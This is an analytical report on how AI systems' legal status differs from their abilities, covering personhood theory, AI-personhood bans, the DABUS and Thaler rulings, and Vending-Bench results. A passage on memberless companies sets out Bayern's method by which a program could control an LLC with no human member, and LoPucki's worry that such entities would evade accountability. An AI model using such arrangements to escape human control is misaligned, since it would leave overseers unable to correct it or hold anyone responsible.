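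Powers also differ from permissions. Suppose a café has let a purchasing clerk deal with a supplier for years, then privately forbids him to spend more than $500. If he orders $800 worth of beans and the supplier doesn't know about the limit, the café may still owe the full amount under the doctrine of apparent authority. The clerk had the power to bind the café to that order, but not permission to do so. An AI agent may have permission without the power, because its owner can allow it to sign contracts in its own name but cannot give it a power that the law withholds.

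### Holding rights and exercising them

Legal theorists disagree about how much legal personhood requires. On one version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, anything that holds a single legal right or duty is a legal person. He objects that animal welfare laws plausibly give animals some rights, and that enslaved people in the American South could appeal criminal convictions, yet lawyers classify both as legal nonpersons.

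Kurki prefers to treat personhood as a bundle of legal positions, not all of which a legal person needs. He divides the bundle into passive and active personhood. The passive part includes protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, freedom from being owned, and standing in court. The active part includes administering these rights without a representative, for example by entering contracts, and bearing legal responsibility for one's actions.

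He illustrates the division with an infant called Mari and an adult called Solveig. Both can be parties to a contract and to a lawsuit over it. A representative makes Mari's contracts for her, decides whether to sue and carries out any duties that arise. Solveig does all of this herself. Mari is only a passive legal person, while Solveig is both passive and active. Passive personhood requires no sophisticated action, but active personhood requires some understanding of contracts and other legal institutions.

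Passive personhood is no evidence of skill, but active personhood is indirect evidence, because lawmakers usually grant it to those they expect to use it competently. If a parliament granted AI systems active personhood after testing their competence, however, the test results would be better evidence than the grant.

An AI system could also have rights without being a legal person. In the chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots. He thinks the act would give the robots rights in one sense if they matter morally in themselves, but he doubts that it would make them legal persons. He would probably call them persons if nobody could own them and the law treated an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. Any list that records legal status therefore needs separate entries for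 having a legal right and being a legal person.

Part of the disagreement is about what a right is. According to the will theory, a person holds a right if she can make legally enforceable choices about somebody else's duty. The café owner has a right to her beans because she can demand them or release the supplier from the duty to deliver them. According to the interest theory, she has a right because the supplier's duty serves her interests. Many supporters of the will theory deny that animals can have rights, since animals cannot demand them.

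Under the will theory, an agent must be able to understand and make choices before it can hold a right, so holding a right is evidence of that skill. This is only a weak reason to list rights as AI abilities, because the list can record the skill directly, and that entry will stay accurate when the law changes.

Kurki explains that in European civil-law systems, "legal capacity" traditionally means being able to hold rights, which even infants can do. Disability lawyers often use the same phrase for being able to make legally effective decisions. A reader who sees "capacity" on a list of AI abilities could reasonably take it to mean either of these, or a skill.

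Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention distinguished legal capacity from mental capacity. Legal capacity means holding rights and duties and exercising them. Mental capacity means decision-making skills, which vary between people and can change with circumstances. The committee concluded that governments must not use a lack of mental capacity, real or perceived, to deny somebody legal capacity, and that they should help people make their own decisions instead of appointing someone to decide for them.

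Not every government accepts the conclusion. Canada and Australia, for example, ratified the convention with statements that preserved substitute decision-making in some circumstances. But legal status and skill are different things even if those governments are right. When a court removes a man's power to sell his house because he has dementia, it treats his loss of skill as a reason for changing his legal status, so the two can't be the same. The committee also describes legal capacity as an "ability", so the word alone isn't enough to decide what belongs on a list of abilities.

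### Rights without skills, and skills without rights

Infants are the clearest evidence that legal rights do not require skills. A child can own a house before she can talk, and if somebody injures her, she can sue for damages through a representative. Many language models would pass a test of legal reasoning on which she would score zero, but they have no enforceable rights.

A 2017 New Zealand statute declares the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua, a legal person with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. Two human guardians act in its name, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the Crown. If a list of abilities included every legal power an entity holds, it would credit the river with "can make a contract", even though the river cannot read, but would not credit a model that drafted the contract for the guardians.

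Some theorists would reject the river as a test case. Chesterman mentions the argument that giving nature personhood is merely a device that lets humans sue on its behalf. In a 2019 chapter, Kurki denies that bodies of water are legal persons, even if a legislature declares that they are, because they lack the kind of value he thinks a holder of claims must have. These objections weaken the example of the river but not that of infants, whose rights almost nobody disputes.

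Under the common-law doctrine of coverture in nineteenth-century England, a wife's legal status largely merged into her husband's. She might run a shop, keep its accounts and bargain with its suppliers, but with some exceptions she could not own the stock or make contracts for herself. The Married Women's Property Act 1882, which took effect on 1 January 1883, let wives hold property separately and make contracts that bound it. The Act gave the shopkeeper new legal powers without making her any better at bargaining.

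English wives gained their rights in stages, and an earlier act of 1870 had already let them keep their own wages. A list with one box for rights would have had to show either no change or a complete change in 1870. Kurki similarly objects that the Orthodox View struggles to describe women's gradual progress towards full legal personhood.

Corporations are harder to classify. Chesterman reports that they can typically sue, make contracts, take on debt, own property and commit crimes. So they have many rights and powers, but lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a corporation does anything itself. He describes several theories of its personality:

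- On the aggregate theory, a corporation is a legal device that lets a group of people deal with outsiders collectively, and more cheaply than through separate contracts.
- The fiction and concession theories treat its personality as something the legal system chooses to give it. The US Supreme Court described a corporation in 1819 as "existing only in contemplation of law".
- Realists hold that corporations exist before the law recognises them and can act independently of their members.

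If the fiction theory is right, a corporation is like the Whanganui River in that it has legal rights but relies on people to act for it. If the realists are right, it may also have skills of its own. Suppose a chain of cafés replaces all its coffee buyers at once. It keeps its contracts and its claims against suppliers, but it may become much worse at choosing beans. This suggests that the skill belonged to the buyers. A realist could reply that some of the skill was in the company's manuals, routines and software, which the new buyers inherit.

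The dispute affects AI systems because a company can let software do its buying. The company would then be the party to each contract, and the software would supply the skill. Listing the company's rights among the software's abilities would be as misleading as saying that an employee who buys coffee for the company owns the coffee. This mistake is easy to make with recent proposals for companies managed by AI agents.

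### Contracts through software

The café owner's agent can already make her a party to a contract without being a legal person. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. An electronic agent under the act is a program or other automated means that initiates actions or responds to messages without human review, and the word "agent" does not make it a legal person.

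The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a similar model law on automated contracting in 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human intervened. Unless the parties agree otherwise, each automated action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose.

These rules cover practices that existed before modern AI agents. Chesterman gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which algorithms make agreements with each other on behalf of people and firms. *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract* (Linarelli, 2019) describes Fizzy, flight-delay insurance from the French company AXA. If a flight arrived more than two hours late, the software notified the passenger and sent compensation without waiting for a claim. The parties to the agreement were the passenger and AXA, not the software.

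In the café, the agent has the wide ability to place an order that binds its owner, but it lacks the legal power to bind itself. The supplier gets a valid order either way, so this difference may have little effect unless the bill goes unpaid, in which case it determines whom the supplier can sue.

Linarelli argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could be a contract party in its own right. He relies on the objective theory of contract, under which English and American courts decide whether an agreement exists by looking at what the parties said and did, not what they were thinking. The American judge Learned Hand wrote that, except in cases such as mutual mistake, a party is bound by the usual meaning of his words even if "twenty bishops" proved that he meant something else. Linarelli compares this with the Turing test, which also depends on outward behaviour. A machine passes if a questioner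 cannot reliably tell its written answers from a human's.

Kurki takes a similar view of what contracting requires in a 2019 chapter. It would be enough if other people could rely on an AI to adjust its later behaviour to what it had signed, even if it had no felt experience of understanding the contract. Researchers could test for this without giving the system any legal standing, for example by checking whether it keeps the agreements it makes in a simulated market.

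Neither argument shows that an AI system with the skill also has the power. The objective theory is a test of whether two parties have reached an agreement. It doesn't cover who may be a party, and Linarelli acknowledges that contract law alone may be unable to answer that prior question. If a supplier negotiated with a highly skilled AI system that the law did not recognise as a party, there would be every sign of an agreement, but nobody on the other side would be bound by it.

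### Laws on AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Idaho and Utah laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports, and North Dakota's law does the same. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

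Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI systems from the state's legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". The Senate passed it 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it that month, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House passed a bill to ban AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported further progress in April. Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri had bills pending in June.

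These laws and bills apply to AI systems regardless of what the systems can do. Washington's bill would deny personhood to AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. None of the measures expires or distinguishes today's systems from later ones, so a far more capable system would have the same status. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on the California Law Review's website, observes that states that deny personhood to AI have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Embryos cannot reason or act, so those laws do not base personhood on ability.

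Liability is one of the main motives for denying AI legal personhood. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gives the example of a company that blames a self-driving car's technology for a crash to avoid responsibility. California deals with this more directly, through a rule that applies whether or not an AI system is declared a person. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

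A ban on personhood alone would not stop the café owner's agent from ordering beans, because the agent orders them in her name. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further, preventing AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The ban on managing accounts would restrict control of money no matter who owns it, so it could take away a broad ability that an agent has now. The ban on AI ownership would mostly confirm existing law.

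Delaware, by contrast, is considering a draft law that would create a type of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company and let AI agents serve as its legally recognised managers. The draft had not been introduced in the state's legislature when Quinn (2026) described it on 19 November 2026 in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* adds that lawmakers are expected to consider it in January. Each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The AI agent would have to log its actions.

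WHYY describes the agent itself as able to own assets and file lawsuits, while Quinn describes it as the manager of a company. These legal positions differ because a manager exercises powers on behalf of a company, which can remain the owner of the assets and the party to any lawsuit. Recognition as a manager would still change an AI system's legal status. Most jurisdictions require directors to be human. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, but Chesterman reports that the appointment had no legal effect and the firm merely treated Vital as a board member with observer status.

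Argentina's government has proposed companies that could operate without human employees. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the *Financial Times* in June 2026 under the name "non-human corporation". Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), published by the Spanish news agency EFE in September, reported that the bill was in committee and would give AI legal personality. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial* says instead that the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, and that a program such as ChatGPT would not become a legal person. This second reading fits the bill better, since the bill reforms company law and creates new types of company. The text may change, because in August the leader of the governing party's senators said she wanted the bill to require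 each such company to have identifiable humans responsible for it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that personhood would leave nobody to hold accountable, since prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that authorities could fine such entities, seize their assets or dissolve them, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Both men were concerned with how to enforce duties, but an AI system could in principle have duties without rights.

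### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that obey those duties, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. It calls an entity a "legal actor" if the law treats the entity's actions as its own and imposes duties on it, even if it has no rights. The paper points out that the reverse already exists, since young children and people in a coma have legal rights but aren't expected to meet the duties of competent adults.

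Skill matters more under the proposal than under passive personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues think that an entity can suitably bear duties if it can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. For example, if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The ordering agent might similarly have a duty to refuse an order for stolen goods if it could recognise them.

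Having a legal duty is separate from being able to fulfil it. An AI agent may be able to follow a law that does not apply to it, and a legislature could impose a duty that current agents are too unreliable to meet. A list of a system's abilities should therefore include how well it identifies and follows legal rules, which testers can measure. The duties that bind it should be listed under its legal status.

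Whether a legal actor would count as a legal person depends on the theory of personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues reserve "person" for entities with both rights and duties, so they can remain neutral about AI personhood. One version of the Orthodox View requires only a right *or* a duty, so a single duty would make a legal actor a person. If a state bans AI personhood, a legislature that wanted to impose duties on AI systems there would need to check which meaning the ban uses.

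Enforcement is the main practical difficulty. Chesterman points out that courts usually award damages in civil cases, and that only someone who can own property can pay them. If the ordering agent had a duty to compensate suppliers but could own nothing, a supplier would still need to sue the café owner. Kurki suggests in a 2019 chapter that the authorities could disable a disobedient AI. This might deter a system that pursued goals, even one with no concern for its own survival, because it could not achieve them while disabled, but it would not repay the supplier.

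O'Keefe and colleagues present duties for AI as a complement to the liability of developers and users, and do not rely on agents to pay for the harm they cause. They argue that developers and users should be obliged to ensure that their agents follow the law. They think this arrangement would be most useful where liability is a weak safeguard, as in government work, since legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

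O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge slavery as a disturbing precedent because enslaved people, as they describe it, had legal duties but no rights. Kurki's example of criminal appeals suggests that the law did not deprive enslaved people of every right. O'Keefe and colleagues reject slave codes as a model for anything. They also doubt that a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became important to its economy, because people might be strongly tempted to grant them rights as well as duties.

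## Owning property and intellectual property

A woman who owns a cottage can live in it, lock it, rent it out, sell it or leave it to her children. Lawyers usually treat ownership as a collection of such rights and powers. The standard list comes from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by the Oxford professor A. M. Honoré. *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (Hodgson, 2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on ownership, legal causation and Roman law. Honoré defined ownership as the greatest interest in a thing that a mature legal system recognises, and named eleven "incidents" that normally make it up. An owner can lack some of them. If the woman lets the cottage for a year, she still owns it, although the tenant has the right to possess it until the lease ends.

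If the cottage has an electronic lock and the woman lets an AI agent run it as a holiday rental, the agent can do much of what an owner does, even though it has no legal title.

| Incident | What the owner has | What the agent can do without title |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive control, which a court will restore if somebody takes it | Operate the lock and keep people out |
| Right to use | Personal use and enjoyment | Run its own server in the spare room |
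| Right to manage | The say over who uses the cottage and on what terms | Choose guests, dates and prices |
| Right to the income | The rent | Collect the rent in an account it controls |
| Right to the capital | Freedom to sell, give away, use up or destroy the cottage | Let the pipes freeze, but not sell the cottage as its own |
| Right to security | Protection against losing the cottage without consent, with some exceptions | Nothing |
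| Transmissibility | The power to pass the cottage to heirs | Give a successor the lock codes, but not the title |
| Absence of term | An interest with no fixed end date | Nothing |
| Duty to prevent harm | A duty not to use the cottage in ways that hurt others | Have a loose roof tile repaired |
| Liability to execution | The risk that creditors take the cottage for unpaid debts | Nothing |
| Residuary character | The return of full rights when a lease ends | Nothing |

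All eleven incidents are legal positions. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* sorts them into Hohfeld's four relations and their correlatives. The last column lists facts about control, and a burglar who changed the lock codes could do most of the same things. Only some of them take much skill. Having an interest with no end date takes none, but setting prices that keep the cottage full through the winter is difficult, and a list of abilities could record it as managing property.

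Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?*, made a similar distinction. He wrote that electronic systems already carry out property transactions, but many people would be uncomfortable if the systems owned the assets themselves. He added that a corporation can act only through human agents, while an autonomous system can act without anyone telling it to. On that view, the agent in the cottage has skill that a corporation itself lacks, even though the corporation has title to property and the agent does not.

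### Inventors and patent owners

Owning intellectual property depends more on the law than owning a cottage does. An agent that controls a cottage's lock can keep people out whatever the law says, but nothing similar protects a published idea. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Without that right, an inventor can use the idea or keep it secret, but cannot stop anyone who has learned it from using it.

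The skill and the legal status are also more closely related. A system that devises a new container has done what would normally make a human the legal inventor, and the inventor is normally the first person entitled to the patent. If any legal status belongs on a list of abilities, "inventor" looks like a good candidate.

Being an inventor is different from owning a patent. An engineer who invents something as part of her job is usually listed on the patent as its inventor, but her employer owns it. Companies can own patents in the United States, but courts there have held that neither corporations nor sovereign states can be inventors, according to Law & Crime.

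Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, has been testing the law on this since 2018. He owns a system called DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, which he credits with two inventions. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges, so that containers lock together and are easier to grip. The other is an emergency light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. Thaler filed patent applications in 18 jurisdictions. He originally named DABUS as the inventor and claimed the patents for himself as its owner.

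Thaler never asked for DABUS to own anything. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, a summary by the group behind the applications, states that DABUS has no rights, including property rights. Even if he had won everywhere, DABUS still could not have owned a patent.

### The DABUS decisions

The United Kingdom's patent office treated both of Thaler's applications as withdrawn, and he lost every appeal. Lord Kitchin (2023) gave the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. The Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention, and a patent can be granted only to the inventor or to someone whose right to it comes from the inventor, such as an employer. Kitchin concluded that the inventor must be a natural person (a human being). DABUS was not a person of any kind, so Thaler could not get a right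 to a patent from it.

Thaler's other argument relied on accession, the doctrine by which a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. He said that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. Kitchin replied that accession applies to new physical property that comes from existing physical property, and that there was no principled basis for extending it to ideas for devices.

One judge in the court below, Lord Justice Birss, agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed. Thaler had honestly said who he believed the inventor was, and Birss thought it was not the patent office's job to decide whether Thaler's claim to the patents was sound.

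In the United States, the result depended largely on the word "individuals", which the Patent Act uses for inventors. In August 2022, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the word means human beings, according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023, as Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision* reports.

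South Africa issued a patent in 2021 that named DABUS as inventor and Thaler as owner. Its patent office checks whether an application is formally in order, but not whether the invention is new or useful. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks these basic requirements probably explain why the office granted the patent. When Thaler cited the South African patent in the United States, the Federal Circuit answered that the South African office had not been interpreting the American statute.

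About a week after the South African patent, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian law. A larger panel of the same court reversed him in April 2022, and Australia's High Court declined to take the case.

India is the latest country to refuse to recognise an AI as an inventor. Its patent office held that an inventor must be a natural or legally recognised person who can hold and transfer rights, according to the European Commission's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (July 2026). The office also found that the container in the application was obvious given earlier designs, so the application would have failed even with a human inventor.

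The Artificial Inventor Project reported in March 2026 that Japan, Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia had refused the applications with no further appeal possible. Appeals were pending in Canada, Brazil, South Korea, New Zealand and China, and Singapore had not yet examined its application.

### Naming the human instead

Thaler has had more success naming himself as the inventor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that an inventor must be human, but that a person can qualify by making a contribution that significantly influenced the overall result. The type and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. The court accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention, because the added statement made no legal difference. The application then went back to the German patent office for examination.

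A Swiss court reached a similar result in June 2025. It held that Thaler was the inventor because he had at least helped to supply data and train DABUS, had accepted its finished solutions, and had recognised that they amounted to an invention.

The European Patent Office, which is separate from the German and Swiss offices, had already refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. In February 2026, one of its appeal boards also refused a new application that named Thaler. According to the office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), Thaler's form named him as the inventor, but an attached statement said that DABUS had "conceived" the invention and recognised its novelty. The board found the two incompatible. It agreed that people can in principle be inventors of things they develop with AI, but did not decide how much a person must contribute.

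Thaler then offered a version with only his name on the form. The board accepted that this might solve the problem but ruled that it came too late. The examiners had twice invited him to file a new request, and he had declined. In September 2025, the High Court in London refused a similar British application, also because the attached statement undermined his claim to be the inventor. The Court of Appeal would not hear a further appeal.

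The German court and the European board considered the same machine, DABUS, and the same invention, a container, but reached different conclusions about nearly the same sentence. One of Thaler's European requests used the German wording that the court had accepted. The board rejected it partly because he had written it on a form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor. The German form also covered sole inventors, and on it Thaler had expressly stated that the inventor was the applicant.

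### Copyright and *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Thaler brought a parallel case about the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture produced by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. He applied to register it in the United States. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), he listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because its policy requires a human author, and a district court upheld the refusal.

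The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit agreed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025), which addressed whether a non-human machine can be an author under the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so the court looked at how its provisions use the word. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Robots Are Coming—But They Still Can’t Register Copyright*, the court reasoned that an author must be able to hold property because copyright belongs first to the author. The court also reasoned that the length of a copyright usually depends on the author's lifetime, and machines do not have lifetimes in that sense.

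Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required* explains that the court relied on the text as a whole, along with the Copyright Office's long-standing view that authors are human, which Congress adopted in 1976. The court did not claim that each provision alone would exclude machines. By itself, the provision about property would also exclude some human authors. Under coverture, for example, English law gave a husband the money his wife earned from her novels, but she was still their author.

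The ruling still allows copyright in many works that people make with AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that it will have little practical effect, since applicants can name the person who created, operated or used the system as the author. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* notes that whether Thaler himself could have been the author remains open. He had argued that he made the picture by making the machine, but the court held that he had waived the argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025).

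On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case, but a refusal to hear an appeal does not mean the Court agrees with the ruling.

American copyright law can also treat someone who didn't write a work as its author. When employees write a manual as part of their jobs, for example, their employer is normally the legal author. A software company can therefore be the legal author of a manual it couldn't have written without people, while a model that wrote an equally good manual by itself would not be its legal author.

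### What the rulings show about ability

These defeats do not show that AI systems cannot invent or write. In the British case, the patent office could not check Thaler's account of how DABUS worked, so every court assumed it was true. Thaler lost even though this assumption favoured him on the only point that concerned DABUS's abilities. Kitchin stressed that nobody had investigated whether DABUS really created the inventions. In describing what it had supposedly done, he avoided the word "invent" and wrote that it had created or generated "technical advances".

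The South African patent is no better as evidence that DABUS can invent, because the office that granted it does not assess inventions. The European board said that inventing with an AI system always requires some human input or influence, and the Swiss court described what Thaler had contributed. These statements count a little against the claim that DABUS worked alone. But both tribunals were looking for a human who could fill the legal role of inventor, and they did not try to measure how much of the work DABUS had done.

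India's finding that the container was obvious comes closest to an assessment of skill, since it concerns the quality of the invention. But the Artificial Inventor Project says that both inventions passed a preliminary British examination for novelty and inventiveness before the dispute over DABUS began. A finding about one container would also be weak evidence of how well a system can invent in general.

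A better test would use the patent examiners' criteria but ignore who gets the patent. Testers could give several systems and several human engineers the same design problems, remove the names from the results, and ask examiners which results were new, useful and not obvious. They would also need to record how much help each system received. A system's score would measure its narrow ability to invent, and would be the same in South Africa as in Britain.

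The rulings do bear on what AI systems can do in one sense. A company that relies on an AI system to invent may be unable to patent the results unless a person contributed enough to be the inventor. This affects how useful the system is to the company, and so its place in an economist's forecast. The limit would be on how much protection the company can get for the system's inventions, and a better model might not change that.

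### Companies without human members

The courts in the DABUS cases kept returning to the fact that a machine is not a legal person. Companies are legal persons, so an AI system might get the benefits of ownership by running one. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing law already allows this. He relied on the limited liability company, or LLC, a type of American business that is legally separate from its owners, who are known as members. His basic method has four steps:

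1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC the assets that the program will need.
4. She withdraws, and the LLC carries on with no members.

The last step is the weak one, because under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for many state laws, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Yampolskiy's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* (2018) describes a version with two companies that avoids this. One person sets up both LLCs, puts a separate program in control of each, and makes each LLC a member of the other. She then withdraws from both, leaving each company as the other's only member.

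Chesterman summarises the argument differently, with the AI system itself joining the company as a member before the human resigns. That version would work only if the law allowed an AI system to be a member. In the version with two companies, the only members are companies, which the law already recognises.

Another American law professor, Lynn LoPucki, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. Companies can move easily from one legal system to another, and governments that compete for registrations have little reason to be strict. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to be especially successful at crime because there would be nobody to imprison.

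One objection is that courts would not read the law this way. Chesterman calls Bayern's interpretation "somewhat tortured". In the British DABUS case, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing said that Parliament plainly did not have thinking machines in mind when it passed the Patents Act and would have to amend the Act to cover them. A judge could reason similarly about LLCs, because the legislatures that let companies be members of other companies probably did not foresee two companies being each other's only members. Bayern's defenders could answer that the patent courts relied mainly on the wording of their statutes, and that the wording of LLC statutes may support his reading.

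Other objections concern the consequences. Yampolskiy worries that companies run by AI would never die or divide their wealth among heirs, and could use that wealth to gain political influence. This is a reason for legislatures to close the loophole, if there is one, but it does not show that Bayern misread the law.

No well-known court decision has upheld a company of this kind, and in 2018 Yampolskiy still described such a ruling as a possibility. Registration would be weak evidence that such a company is legally valid, because many American states let people form an LLC without naming its members. An official could register one of these companies without knowing it, and its human founder might withdraw only later. Delaware's draft law for companies with AI managers would not settle the question, because each company would still have a member.

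### Whose ability is it?

Suppose the arrangement with two companies works, and one of them buys the cottage. Its program can now rent out the cottage, have the roof repaired and sell the place through the company. The program has gained a wide ability, but the company is the one that owns the cottage.

But the company owns the cottage however good or bad its program is. Yampolskiy points out that the arrangement requires no particular intelligence. The program could be a few rules for buying and selling shares, a random number generator or a simulation of an amoeba. The entry therefore does not describe a skill, since it is as true of a simulated amoeba as of an expert property manager.

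Such a company can own property because the statute allows it to, and the operating agreement determines which program controls that property. Chesterman similarly argues that if AI systems were themselves recognised as legal persons, the capacity to own property would follow from that recognition rather than be a reason for granting it.

"Can own property" therefore mostly describes the statute, and "owns this cottage" mostly describes the paperwork, while "can manage a cottage" describes the program. The program might itself be property, because its founder could transfer the rights in it to the company along with everything else, and the company would then own both the program and the cottage.

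## Earning, controlling and owning money

When people say that a woman "has money", they usually mean that she owns it and can spend it, and sometimes also that she is good with it. Owning money, controlling it, and being skilled at earning and managing it are easy to confuse because some people, such as a prosperous shopkeeper, do all three, but a person can do any one without the others.

| Skill | Control | Title | Example |
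|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A financial adviser whose clients place every order themselves |
| No | Yes | No | A spendthrift teenager who knows his mother's card number |
| No | No | Yes | A widow with severe dementia whose daughter manages her savings |
| Yes | Yes | No | A fund manager who invests other people's pensions |
| Yes | No | Yes | An expert investor whose accounts a court has frozen |
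| No | Yes | Yes | A lottery winner who loses the whole prize within a year |

Roman law had a standard way to give someone control of money without ownership. A slave could own nothing, but a master could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for him to manage. It might contain cash, livestock, a workshop or even other slaves. Some slaves used the fund to run businesses, and some saved enough to buy their freedom. The fund still belonged to the master, who could take it back at any time.

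If a slave bought wool on credit and didn't pay, the merchant could sue the master, but usually only for the value of the fund minus what the slave owed the master. For example, if the fund held 1,000 sesterces and the slave owed his master 300, a merchant owed 900 could recover 700. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots on this model. Under his proposal, a supplier could collect a debt from an agent's fund even though the agent owned nothing. The comparison covers only who managed the money and who owned it, and it does not imply that AI systems are wronged as slaves were.

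### Skill at earning money

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later led Microsoft's AI division, wanted to test what AI can do in the world, not only what it can say. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns.

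In Suleyman's test, a human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. The test therefore measures the AI's skill, while people keep legal ownership and much of the control. Suleyman thought a system might pass in as little as two years. In January 2026 he restated the challenge and specified that the AI must make the money legally, as Agarwal reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

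*Vending-Bench 2* is a smaller, simulated version of this challenge, run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. It gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model must pay a $2 daily fee for the machine, and it is eliminated if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

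All of this money is imaginary, so the models control and own none of it. Because every model starts with the same amount, differences in the final balance mostly reflect what the models did. The scores below are averages of five or six runs. Most come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Developer | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
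| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its starting $500 by 31, while Suleyman asked for a factor of ten starting from $100,000. The smaller sum is much easier to multiply, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Astra also made only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn.

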